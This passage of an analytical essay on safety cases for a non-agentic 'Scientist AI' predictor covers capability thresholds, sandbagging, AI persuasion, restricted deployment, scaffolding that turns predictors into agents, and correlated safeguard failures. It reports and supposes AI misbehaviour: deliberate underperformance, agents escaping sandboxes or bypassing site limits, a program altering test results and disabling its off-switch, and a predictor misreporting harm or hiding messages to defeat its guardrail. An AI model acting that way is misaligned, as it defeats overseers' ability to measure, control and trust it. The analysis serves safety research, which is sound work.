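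| Best-effort elicitation | Better prompts, extra tools and fine-tuning until the gains level off | The same, plus protection against deliberate failure |
| Safety margin | A threshold well below the dangerous level | The same |

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Goemans and colleagues start with the threat models that demand the least skill, because an AI that can't enable a simple attack is unlikely to enable a hard one. They base the threshold on human performance. In their example, the AI must not raise an amateur's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so evaluators have to measure how well amateurs and apprentices perform without the AI. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety margin that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools. Once improvements use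 up the margin, the developer needs a new safety case.

The template covers only known kinds of attack. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline quickly. That part of the case is a control argument, and it fails if harm happens faster than anyone can react.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect inability arguments. A direct argument has the model attempt the manipulation and shows that it fails. One result the paper would count as sufficient is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. By the earlier calculation, this takes about 4,600 attempts without a success, each with a human participant. Even at a success rate that low, the chance of at least one success would grow with the number of attempts, whereas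 doubt about whether the predictor lacks the skill altogether does not grow this way.

An indirect argument shows that the model lacks a capability every attack requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They consider indirect arguments weaker, because a model might find a form of attack that doesn't need the missing capability.

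The Scientist AI is a poor candidate for an indirect argument. LawZero wants it to predict how agents plan and deceive, and its guardrail works only if the predictor can forecast the consequences of an answer. If the predictor had a harmful goal, it could use the same ability to choose answers that would lead to harm.

### Persuasion by systems that only answer

Persuasion matters for this fallback because a system can attempt it even if its readers are its only access to the outside world. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world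 champions. The debaters chose the issues, were offered cash prizes and spent about eight paid hours on research.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

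A safety case with the threshold "no more persuasive than a human expert" would therefore fail for current chatbots. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues still thought safety cases for the systems of the time could rely on inability to manipulate.

Whether the result applies to a predictor depends on what the predictor may output. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied, as its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When they limited an AI to about 51 words per reply and human writing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. A predictor that returns a single number can't persuade people by supplying many facts, although the number may still influence them, as in the election example. If the predictor also outputs the Explainer's statements, it can present arguments. Limiting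 their length would make them less persuasive but not ineffective, since the restricted AI still matched the trained debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points.

The experiments also tested whether AI could change people's views of a policy, not whether it could get an operator to break a safety rule. Dassanayake and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people into disabling oversight. So the evidence undermines the general claim that AI can't persuade people, but it doesn't show that a predictor could talk its operators into switching off a monitor.

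### Can't or won't?

A low score on a capability test shows inability only if the predictor performed as well as it could. The natural reason to believe it did is that it has no goal that a low score would serve. But if we rely on that reason, the evidence for the fallback assumes goal-freeness, which is the claim the fallback is supposed to back up. Without that assumption, a low score may be almost worthless as evidence, as in the earlier example of a test for cyberattack skills.

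Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described it as hypothetical and less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. But it is the main worry for a fallback against hidden goals. Manipulation is the worst case because, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out, deceiving evaluators about one's abilities is itself manipulation. A predictor that was good at manipulating people could therefore be good at hiding that ability.

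One way to catch sandbagging comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians check whether patients are faking memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a set of yes/no questions should get about half of them right by guessing. The chance of guessing 30 or fewer out of 100 correctly is about one in 25,000, so a patient who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports a trial of this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The test didn't expose them, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A predictor could evade the test more easily by returning 0.5 for every question.

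Experienced testers also do badly at detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models and another try to find out which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the testers had classified one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and mistaken all three decoys for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

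### Fine-tuning as a way round

An inability argument requires an upper limit on what the predictor can do, but it doesn't require anyone to detect sandbagging. Fine-tuning can help to establish that limit because it adjusts the network towards correct answers, whatever the reason for the wrong ones. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, which made the sandbaggers harder to identify. For an inability argument, this error is on the safe side because it overstates what the predictor could do before the training.

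Whether training recovers a hidden ability depends on the type of training. Taylor and colleagues found that training on examples from tasks where a model wasn't sandbagging didn't help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, can also fail. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on selected tasks and then tried to recover the hidden ability with rewards. This failed for some models, because there is nothing to reward if a model never makes a good attempt. Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored the ability.

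A newer technique adjusts the network's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used it to recover between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models. But the adjustment depends on whether a model was prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded into sandbagging. If a model sandbagged because of a hidden goal that nobody intended, evaluators wouldn't know which adjustment to look for.

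These results are encouraging, but in all of them researchers had deliberately made the models underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that the hidden abilities of such models may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag because of their own goals. Fine-tuning also needs correct examples, which a developer can collect for questions with known answers, such as whether a past chemical synthesis worked. But nobody has a set of answers that would persuade these particular operators to disable their monitor. Goemans and colleagues add that training on poor examples may leave an ability hidden, and that a well-resourced state may have better examples than the evaluators.

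Suppose an assessor assumes that the predictor has a harmful goal and is still 90% sure that a fine-tuned copy's failure reflects real inability. The conditional failure probability f is then 0.1, so the developer would still need 99.99% confidence in goal-freeness to meet the earlier risk budget of one in 100,000.

### Evidence from data and size

Some evidence of inability doesn't depend on the predictor's cooperation. For example, people can inspect its training data to confirm that it contained nothing about a subject, and the result will be the same whether or not the predictor has a hidden goal.

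O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how durable such ignorance is. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. In the stricter version, a list of keywords removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training a smaller model against the unwanted knowledge, in this case medicine, while it learned everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model protected by data filtering alone.

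Filtering dangerous information out of a predictor's training data has two weaknesses. First, users supply a context with every query, and the models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Second, a capable predictor might work out what the filter removed. Go programs became superhuman by playing games generated from about a page of rules, without human examples of good moves. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal relies on a similar effect, since the predictor would learn partly from data generated by its own model of the world. The better this works, the less we can infer about what the predictor can't do from what was missing in its original data.

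A network's size also limits what it can have memorised, though not what it can work out. A network with a million 8-bit weights can store at most 8 million bits, or about a million characters of text. Developers could add to this evidence by training other networks of the same size on the same data plus examples of the harmful task, and seeing whether any of them succeeds. The result wouldn't depend on the deployed predictor's honesty, although it would still be limited by the quality of the examples.

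### Narrow AI

Narrow AI is deliberately built to lack the abilities it would need to cause harm. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal describes building it either by training a system on a limited dataset for one task or by distilling a general model, which means training a small model to reproduce part of what the larger one does. Limited training data is better evidence of inability for the first kind, because a distilled model also learns from the larger model's outputs. If the larger model might have a hidden goal, someone has to check that those outputs don't pass it on.

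According to the Scientist AI proposal, a narrow AI might be safe to operate if its limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. But narrowness probably wouldn't remove the risk entirely, and several narrow systems could collude. The proposal also recommends restricting a narrow system's abilities to its own field. The Scientist AI itself isn't designed to be narrow, because it has to know a great deal to help with science in general and judge the actions of other AI systems. Choosing a narrow system over a general one also means giving up more capability as general models improve.

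Narrowness protects against some harms better than others. A small predictor trained only on weather measurements to output the chance of a storm has never encountered a sentence or a person, so the claim that it can't talk its operators into disabling a monitor is very strong. But if a fishing fleet sails whenever the predicted chance is below 5%, a single false forecast of 2% could send the boats into a storm. Inability doesn't protect against that harm, because predicting storms is what the system is good at.

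### When no answer can affect the harm

In one extreme case of the 2026 theorem, the predictor's abilities don't matter. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, raise the log-odds of harm H over a whole deployment by more than A_safe. If the system's outputs cannot influence H, the increase is zero for every possible predictor, even one with the goal of causing H, so none counts as dangerous. R_shell is then zero, and so is the theorem's bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor. This conclusion doesn't depend on S (sparsity) or E (limited enrichment), the premises that rely on goals not arising.

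The same reasoning applies in the less extreme case where even the worst possible series of answers would raise the log-odds of H by no more than A_safe. There are still no dangerous predictors. An inability argument requires a somewhat weaker assumption, because it only has to consider the answers that a predictor with these limits could find.

Pₙ can miss hazards that the data don't reveal, so the calculated increase in risk could be zero even when the real risk is higher. A developer therefore has to use knowledge of the actual setting to show that the answers can't matter.

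Few harms that people care about meet this condition. No forecast can cause an earthquake, so a predictor can't be dangerous if H is "a major earthquake strikes the city". But if H is "a thousand people die in an earthquake", a false all-clear could contribute to the deaths by keeping residents in unsafe buildings. The predictor is equally capable in both cases, but only in the second can people's response to its forecast affect whether H happens.

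## Can restricted deployment serve as the fallback?

Restricted deployment leaves the predictor's abilities as they are and limits who may use its answers, and for what. Suppose a research institute lets 20 chemists ask a predictor which compounds might treat a lung disease, and the predictor has a hidden goal that involves getting a toxic compound to patients. It needs a question that gives it an opening, a chemist who reads its distorted answer, and someone who acts on that answer. Each restriction should interrupt a harmful path at a particular step:

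| Restriction | Step it should block | What must be true if the predictor has a harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| No network or tools | The predictor acts without going through a person | Nothing that handles its answers offers another way out |
| Approved questioners | A malicious or careless user asks for something harmful | The harm requires such a user |
| Approved subjects | The predictor gets a question whose answer could do harm | No answer on an approved subject could cause the harm |
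| Human decision before action | A distorted answer leads to an action | The person can recognise a bad answer without the predictor's help |
| Limited duration | Small effects add up, or the predictor waits for an opportunity | The harm takes longer than the deployment, and old answers do no damage later |

Disconnecting the predictor from the internet doesn't address the risk from the toxic compound, because a chemist still receives the answer. It protects against an escape if the software around the predictor is also offline. Lu and Bengio (2026) report in *AI SAFETY* that AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment in 2026 through a service that had limited internet access for downloading software.

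Vetting the chemists mainly reduces m, the risk from misuse and honest mistakes. An approved chemist won't ask for a poison but may well believe a false answer about a drug. Limiting the questions to lung drugs excludes subjects such as elections and power stations, but it doesn't exclude the toxic compound, which is itself a lung drug. The institute also shouldn't use the predictor to decide which questions are on an approved subject, since the predictor could approve questions it can exploit.

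A time limit reduces the number of attempts. For the earlier fallback that misses one attempt in 10,000, cutting the attempts from 10,000 to 100 lowers f from 63% to 1%. The institute loses this benefit if it keeps renewing the trial, and a compound it approves on the last day can still reach patients a year later.

The human decision is the only one of the five that could stop the toxic compound, but it is only as good a fallback as the checks that people can make for themselves. If the chemists test every compound on cells and animals before any patient takes it, the results don't depend on the predictor's output. Chemists who approve a compound after reading only the probability and the explanation have no way to catch a false answer, and the explanation may persuade them to believe it.

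### Answers that people can check

Mathematics has the strongest checks of this kind. Suppose mathematicians ask an AI to prove a conjecture about prime numbers, and it returns a proof too long for anyone to read. If the proof is written in Lean, the proof assistant that checked the *Trident* result, a computer can check every step.

People can check a formal proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because a file that redefined a key term could prove something trivial under a famous name. For this they need to review only the statement and the definitions behind it, and even a conjecture with a very long proof may take only a few lines to state.

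The check works the same way whether the proof comes from an agent or a predictor. The Explainer could propose a proof, or a search program could build one, using the predictor to pick the most promising next step. If the specified harm is that people rely on a false theorem, this check does well on both the goal test and the evidence test. A predictor with a harmful goal could get a false theorem accepted only by exploiting a flaw in the checker, and engineers can look for flaws without involving the predictor by feeding the checker faulty proofs. Programmers can also guard against flaws by writing several kernels independently. If the checker has no exploitable flaw, f stays at zero for this harm however many proofs the predictor submits.

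The scope test reveals the limits of proof checking. A correct theorem can still be dangerous, for instance if it provides a fast way to break a widely used encryption scheme. The check also doesn't cover anything written for people to read. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, but a 30-page explanation of the proof could contain false claims about its applications or arguments meant to influence the reader. Even the formal proof can contain hidden messages, in the names of its lemmas or the choice between equivalent steps. A Lean file can also run programs on the computer that processes it, so a cautious operator would use an isolated machine.

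The strictest deployment would therefore release only the statement, which people wrote, and the kernel's verdict. Mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true but not why. Few other questions have answers that can be checked this way. A chemist can test a compound in the laboratory without trusting the predictor, though the test is slower and less certain than a proof check. Nobody can check a 5% forecast of a bank failure before deciding what to do about it.

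### When is it safe to give no answer?

When the kernel rejects a proof, mathematicians are no worse off than before they submitted it. Other restrictions also protect people by withholding something, so withholding has to be safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that when their system returns no prediction, the people or machines using it do nothing. Where returning no prediction is itself risky, Bengio and colleagues call for a separate analysis of the guardrail's threshold. If the guardrail supervises an agent, someone also has to define a cautious default action.

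Doing nothing is often risky. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Blocking the patch avoids the interruption but leaves the vulnerability open to attackers.

A predictor with a harmful goal could do harm by getting its own warnings withheld. Suppose a town has a 2% chance of a deadly flood without any predictions and a 0.1% chance with accurate warnings. If the predictor exaggerates the harm that each warning would do, the guardrail withholds them all, and the risk stays at 2%, twenty times what it would be with an honest predictor. Yet this predictor doesn't count as dangerous in the 2026 theorem, because the definition compares the deployment with never answering, and here the risk is the same in both cases.

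That is reasonable as long as the town is no worse off than it was without a predictor. But suppose the town comes to rely on the predictor and stops maintaining its river gauges, raising the risk without warnings to 5%. The theorem's measure is still zero, because the town now lacks gauges whether or not the predictor answers. Silence therefore remains a safe option only if the town keeps its gauges working.

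Withholding a forecast can also influence people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the Scientist AI could withhold forecasts that would affect an election. But a newspaper that gets a forecast every week and suddenly gets none may draw its own conclusion. A fixed rule excluding all election forecasts would be safer, because no one could then infer anything about a particular candidate from a missing forecast.

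### How software can turn a predictor into an agent

A restriction on what the predictor does may not restrict the programs that use it. A short program can build an agent out of a goal-free predictor:

1. Store a goal G and a list of possible actions.
2. For each action a, ask the predictor for Q(G | x, do(a)), the probability of reaching G if the program takes that action in the present situation x.
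3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to x and go back to step 2.

Suppose G is "the report shows by Friday that the compound passed its tests". The predictor correctly estimates a 40% chance of G if the program orders another experiment and a 95% chance if it alters the results file, so the program alters the file. If someone plans to switch the program off on Thursday, disabling the switch also raises the probability of G. The predictor answered honestly, but the combined system picks its actions for their effects, which makes it an agent. Evidence that the predictor is goal-free doesn't rule out this risk, so the risk belongs to m.

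If the predictor has a hidden goal, the program makes it more dangerous. The predictor no longer has to persuade anyone, because it can trigger any action on the list by giving that action the highest number. The program also removes several restrictions. It keeps a record that replaces the memory the predictor lacks, it may have network access, and it acts without a human decision. With 50 possible actions and 1,000 rounds, it sends the predictor 50,000 queries.

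In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues use such software deliberately, putting any agency the system needs into a scaffold of ordinary code around the predictor. Their theorem doesn't cover agents built this way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest other ways to make agents less dangerous, including narrowing their range of actions and shortening their planning horizon. Developers can build these limits into their own scaffolds, but any customer who can query the predictor automatically can write the loop above. A deployment that relies on restrictions would therefore have to control automated access, for example by limiting how fast each user can send queries. A person can also run the loop by hand, by repeatedly asking for the best next step and always taking it.

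### How restrictions have held up

AI companies already use restrictions to contain their agents, and several failed in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude model exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and tools. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in an earlier review, the company found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), but did find configuration mistakes that models had used.

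In September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a restricted training environment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

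OpenAI now trains its most capable models offline, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It has also built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if this system goes down, which is a sensible default because interrupting a research job does little harm. But the 35 seconds start with the decision, and in September one alert went unacknowledged for about 15 minutes. OpenAI also has its strongest models test the containment continually. They may find real flaws, but a model with a hidden goal could conceal a flaw in order to exploit it, so a test that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the containment is secure.

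People can also see a warning and misjudge it. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised communication between agents in May but didn't connect it to the wider problem until July. Approving one action at a time has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose individual steps could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to a result its users wouldn't have approved. OpenAI paused internal access and added a monitor that follows whole sequences. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

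All these systems were agents with tools and assigned tasks, so the cases are not evidence that training a predictor produces goals. In its assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models misbehaved only in trying to solve the exercises they were given, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. A predictor that can only return a rounded number also cannot fill in a form or exploit a server, unless a scaffold gives it tools.

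The cases are better evidence about restrictions than about predictors. Operators of a predictor can also overlook a connection, choose a wrong setting or install a stop that doesn't work. The limited damage doesn't show that f is low, because these agents were mostly trying to finish their tasks, not to do harm. Restrictions that fail against such agents would probably fail more often against an AI that was looking for a way to do harm. But we can't estimate f from a list of incidents alone, because we would also need to know how many attempts the restrictions stopped.

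### Loosening the restrictions

Restrictions make a predictor less useful, so its operators will want to relax them if all goes well. Suppose the chemists' institute accepts d = 0.001 and has restrictions with f = 0.01, so that their product just meets a risk budget of one in 100,000. It then admits more chemists, adds subjects, extends the trial, skips animal tests for some compounds and connects the predictor to its ordering software. If each change doubles f, the five together raise it to 0.32, and the risk is 32 times the budget.

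Months without an incident wouldn't justify these changes, because a predictor with a hidden goal would produce the same clean record as a goal-free one if it hadn't yet had a good opportunity to pursue that goal. The record is better evidence about unintentional mistakes, which don't depend on such an opportunity. Gradual release can still reveal failures that earlier tests missed, as OpenAI found during limited internal use.

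The institute should decide in advance what will reopen the safety argument. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: a serious incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model might cross a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. For a predictor, at least these events should reopen the argument:

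- **An incident or near miss.** The estimate of f may be too low, even if nobody came to harm.
- **A new version.** Retraining produces a different predictor, so the old evidence for goal-freeness may not apply to it.
- **New abilities.** These include improvements in other AI systems that people use together with the predictor.
- **A change of use.** Automated queries and the removal of a human check matter most, because they can turn the predictor into part of an agent.
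- **Growing dependence.** If people can no longer manage without the answers, withholding them has stopped being safe.

While the safety argument is unresolved, the institute should either restore the earlier restrictions or switch the predictor off. It can switch it off only if it still employs chemists who can choose compounds without it.

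## What if the AI's hidden goals also defeat the fallback?

Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that a predictor has harmful goals and a 1% chance that its fallback fails. The assessor can multiply these to get a 1 in 10,000 chance that both protections fail, but only if harmful goals don't make the fallback more likely to fail. If harmful goals always make the fallback fail, the chance is 1 in 100.

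### Average failure and failure given a hidden goal

Imagine 10,000 deployments, each with a newly trained predictor. In 100 of them the predictor has a harmful goal, and in 100 of them the fallback fails. The risk depends on how many deployments belong to both groups:

| How the failures are related | Fallback failures among the 100 predictors with a harmful goal | Conditional failure probability f | Both protections fail |
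|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A tenth of the failures have a common cause | about 11 | 0.11 | about 1 in 900 |
| Fully dependent | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The fallback's average failure rate is 1% in every row. Only f affects the risk from hidden goals, because a goal-free predictor poses no such risk for the fallback to stop. Trials with goal-free predictors can therefore be misleading. A fallback could work in all 9,900 deployments with a goal-free predictor and fail in all 100 where the predictor has hidden goals.

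A common cause is a single fault that defeats both protections. For example, the developers might have used the predictor to write the code for its own output limit. If a tenth of each protection's failures have a common cause, that cause has a probability of 0.001. The remaining failures have a probability of about 0.009 for each protection, and if they are independent,

P(both fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

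More than 90% of this total comes from the common cause. Halving each protection's chance of failing for other reasons would only reduce the total to 0.00102. Adding a third protection with the same weakness wouldn't help much. Three independent protections with 1% doubt each would all fail once in a million deployments, but with the common cause they would all fail about once in 1,000.

If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the only safe limit is

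P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of the two doubts

To meet a risk budget of one in 100,000 this way, one of the protections would have to meet it alone, and the other would add nothing to the safety argument.

### The guardrail and the predictor it checks

LawZero's guardrail belongs in the bottom row of the table if the predictor misreports harm. In the earlier toxin example, an honest predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm if the answer is released and 1% if it isn't, so releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by 3.75. If the guardrail withholds any answer that raises them by 0.5 or more, a predictor with the goal of getting this answer released could report 1.5% instead of 30%, which makes the increase 0.41, or report 30% for both cases, which makes it zero. Someone who checked only whether the predictor gives toxin answers a high probability of harm would miss the second misreport, because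 the estimate for releasing the answer is still 30%.

Ordinary code does the subtraction, and engineers can verify that code without trusting the predictor. But correct code will still release the answer if the predictor supplies false numbers. The guardrail works against hidden goals only if the predictor reports harm honestly, so adding it as a fallback makes the argument no stronger than goal-freeness alone. It is still worth having because, with an honest predictor, it lowers m, the risk from misuse and honest mistakes.

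Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor in a way that already takes its guardrail into account, so their theorem covers predictors that misreport harm. Multiplying the theorem's bound by a failure rate for the guardrail would therefore count the guardrail twice.

They respond to the problem of misreporting as they do to inner optimizers, arguing that it takes a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare at any level of loss. They add that a false denial of harm has to agree with the statements the Explainer lists in support, because training penalises contradictions among the stated probabilities. They also suggest starting training with a network whose predictions are all near 50%, which is far from confidently denying harm.

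The guardrail compares two probabilities of harm. If the network outputs 50% for both, the guardrail detects no increase and releases everything. The suggestion about the starting point would help if the guardrail instead used the probability of harm itself.

Defeating the guardrail may also take less coordination than the argument assumes. When estimating harm, a network might ignore whether its answer is issued. Its estimate of the harm added by answering would then be zero on every query. These estimates need not contradict each other, because the network consistently treats its answers as having no effect. That is nearly true for most queries, so the shortcut adds little to the loss unless training includes enough queries where the answer does matter. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum weight on safety-related queries, but this helps only if enough of that weight falls on queries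 where the answer matters. The shortcut would disable the guardrail even in a network with no goals, and if the network also had a harmful goal, the guardrail would not block it.

Bengio and colleagues propose comparing networks with nearly the same loss to check whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which of them are dangerous by some proxy measure. A strong link would mean that training could accidentally favour the dangerous ones. One possible proxy is how far a network underestimates the effect of releasing an answer in cases where people know the effect.

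If misreporting is as rare as Bengio and colleagues expect, that lowers d, the probability that the predictor has a harmful goal it can act on. But it doesn't lower f, because the guardrail offers no protection once the predictor misreports harm.

### Programs that fail together

One fix is to have a different predictor estimate the harm. Since the 1980s, software engineers have studied the similar idea of having separate teams write programs for the same task, so that one program can compensate for another's mistakes. As in the Sizewell B example, these programs tend to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder than others.

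In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the explanation to teams that use different methods. Let a(x) be the chance that a program written by method A fails on input x, and b(x) the same for method B. Then, for a randomly chosen input,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input, and each method fails on 1% of inputs overall:

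| | Method A fails on | Method B fails on | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 1.9% of kind 1; 0.1% of kind 2 | 1.9% of kind 1; 0.1% of kind 2 | 1 in 5,500 |
| Opposite weaknesses | 1.9% of kind 1; 0.1% of kind 2 | 0.1% of kind 1; 1.9% of kind 2 | 1 in 53,000 |

If failures were independent, both would happen together one time in 10,000, so methods with opposite weaknesses do better than independence. If both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Two predictors trained the same way on the same data, from different random starts, are like two programs written by the same method. Their failures are independent at best, and only if every query is equally hard.

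*Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) examines whether making two safety channels more different would justify assuming that they fail independently. In its example, one channel of a reactor's protection system responds to temperature and the other to pressure. The paper concludes that their failures would probably still be positively correlated, although the difference is a good way to make the system more reliable. Managers can force teams to work differently, but nobody has a practical way to judge how much this has reduced the correlation without testing the whole system extensively. A chip that limits the predictor's output and a laboratory test of the compounds the predictor recommends differ at least as much as the temperature and pressure channels, but that alone doesn't make their failures independent.

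These results also assume that inputs arrive at random, but a predictor with a harmful goal may be able to choose when to misbehave. In the row with the same weakness, misbehaving only on inputs of kind 1 would double the rate of joint failure to about one in 2,800. In the row with opposite weaknesses, the choice of kind makes no difference. But all these rates are averages over the programs that the teams might have written. If the two safeguards actually built share a gap, a predictor that finds it can use it every time.

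### Arguments that fail together

A safety argument can have common weaknesses even if the devices it describes do not. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, study arguments with two legs, each of which depends on an assumption. In their main example, an assessor has 10% doubt about each assumption. Even if an assumption is true, the evidence in that leg still leaves 10% doubt about the conclusion. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9). With two legs, the result depends on the chance that both assumptions are false:

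| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0% (they are never false together) | 90% |

In the top row, the second leg adds nothing. The figures stop at 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. Their legs are two lines of evidence for a single claim, while the legs here are goal-freeness and a fallback, but in both cases a second leg that fails whenever the first does is useless.

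Bloomfield and Littlewood expect doubts about different assumptions to be correlated, because finding one assumption false suggests that the assessors "do not understand things well" in general. If a developer discovers a hidden goal in a predictor that had passed every test for one, people should also become less confident in the developer's tests of the output limit, even if the two sets of tests have only their designers in common. Independent reviewers may not be enough to solve this problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of attempts to measure physical constants such as the speed of light, in which physicists around the world, many of them rivals, still overestimated the accuracy of their measurements.

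Evidence can also link two legs of the safety argument directly. If the log of an output limit shows that the predictor was encoding messages in its answers, that is evidence that the limit is working, but it refutes goal-freeness, so the argument then rests on the limit alone.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) modelled a two-legged argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertainties used to calculate how each new piece of evidence affects the rest. The claim was that a program fails on at most one in 1,000 demands. One leg consisted of tests, which relied on an "oracle" to judge whether each result was correct. The other was a formal verification that the program met its specification. Either the oracle or the specification could be wrong, and if one was, the other was more likely to be wrong too.

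In one of their examples, each leg alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. In another, good news from the second leg reduced confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

In the model, a program almost never passes verification against a correct specification unless it is perfect, and in this example the assessor thought there was only about a 1% chance that the program was perfect. But Littlewood and Wright assumed, to be cautious, that every program passes against a wrong specification. A pass was therefore more than 100 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one, and it raised the assessor's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. Since a wrong specification usually came with a wrong oracle, the 10,006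 successful tests lost much of their value.

Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, such as the initial near-certainty that the specification is correct. They leave open whether real experts would ever have beliefs with this effect. They also could not find a case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification reduced confidence. Still, the example shows why nobody should add up favourable results without asking what else could explain them.

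A guardrail that never blocks anything raises the same question. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that a predictor reports harm dishonestly. Some users in a month-long trial will probably ask for something dangerous, so the assessor sees a 99% chance that an honest predictor's guardrail would block at least one answer. If a predictor always reported no increase in harm, its guardrail would never block an answer. If the month passes without a block, the assessor's doubt should therefore rise from 1% to about 50%. This check would miss a predictor that misreported harm only on a few decisive queries, because its guardrail would still block other dangerous answers.

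### What one assessor believes about two legs

Even when two failures are independent in the world, an assessor's estimates of them may not be. Littlewood and Rushby's theorem about a possibly perfect channel allows assessors to multiply two probabilities, but only if both are known. In practice, people have to estimate them. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers were careful or careless. If they were careful, goal-freeness and the fallback each have a 0.1% chance of failing, and if they were careless, each has a 1.9% chance. Both chances are 1% on average, which suggests a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. But the correct calculation averages the products:

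(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 ≈ 0.00018, or about one in 5,500

The two protections fail independently in either scenario. The link between them is the assessor's uncertainty about which scenario is real.

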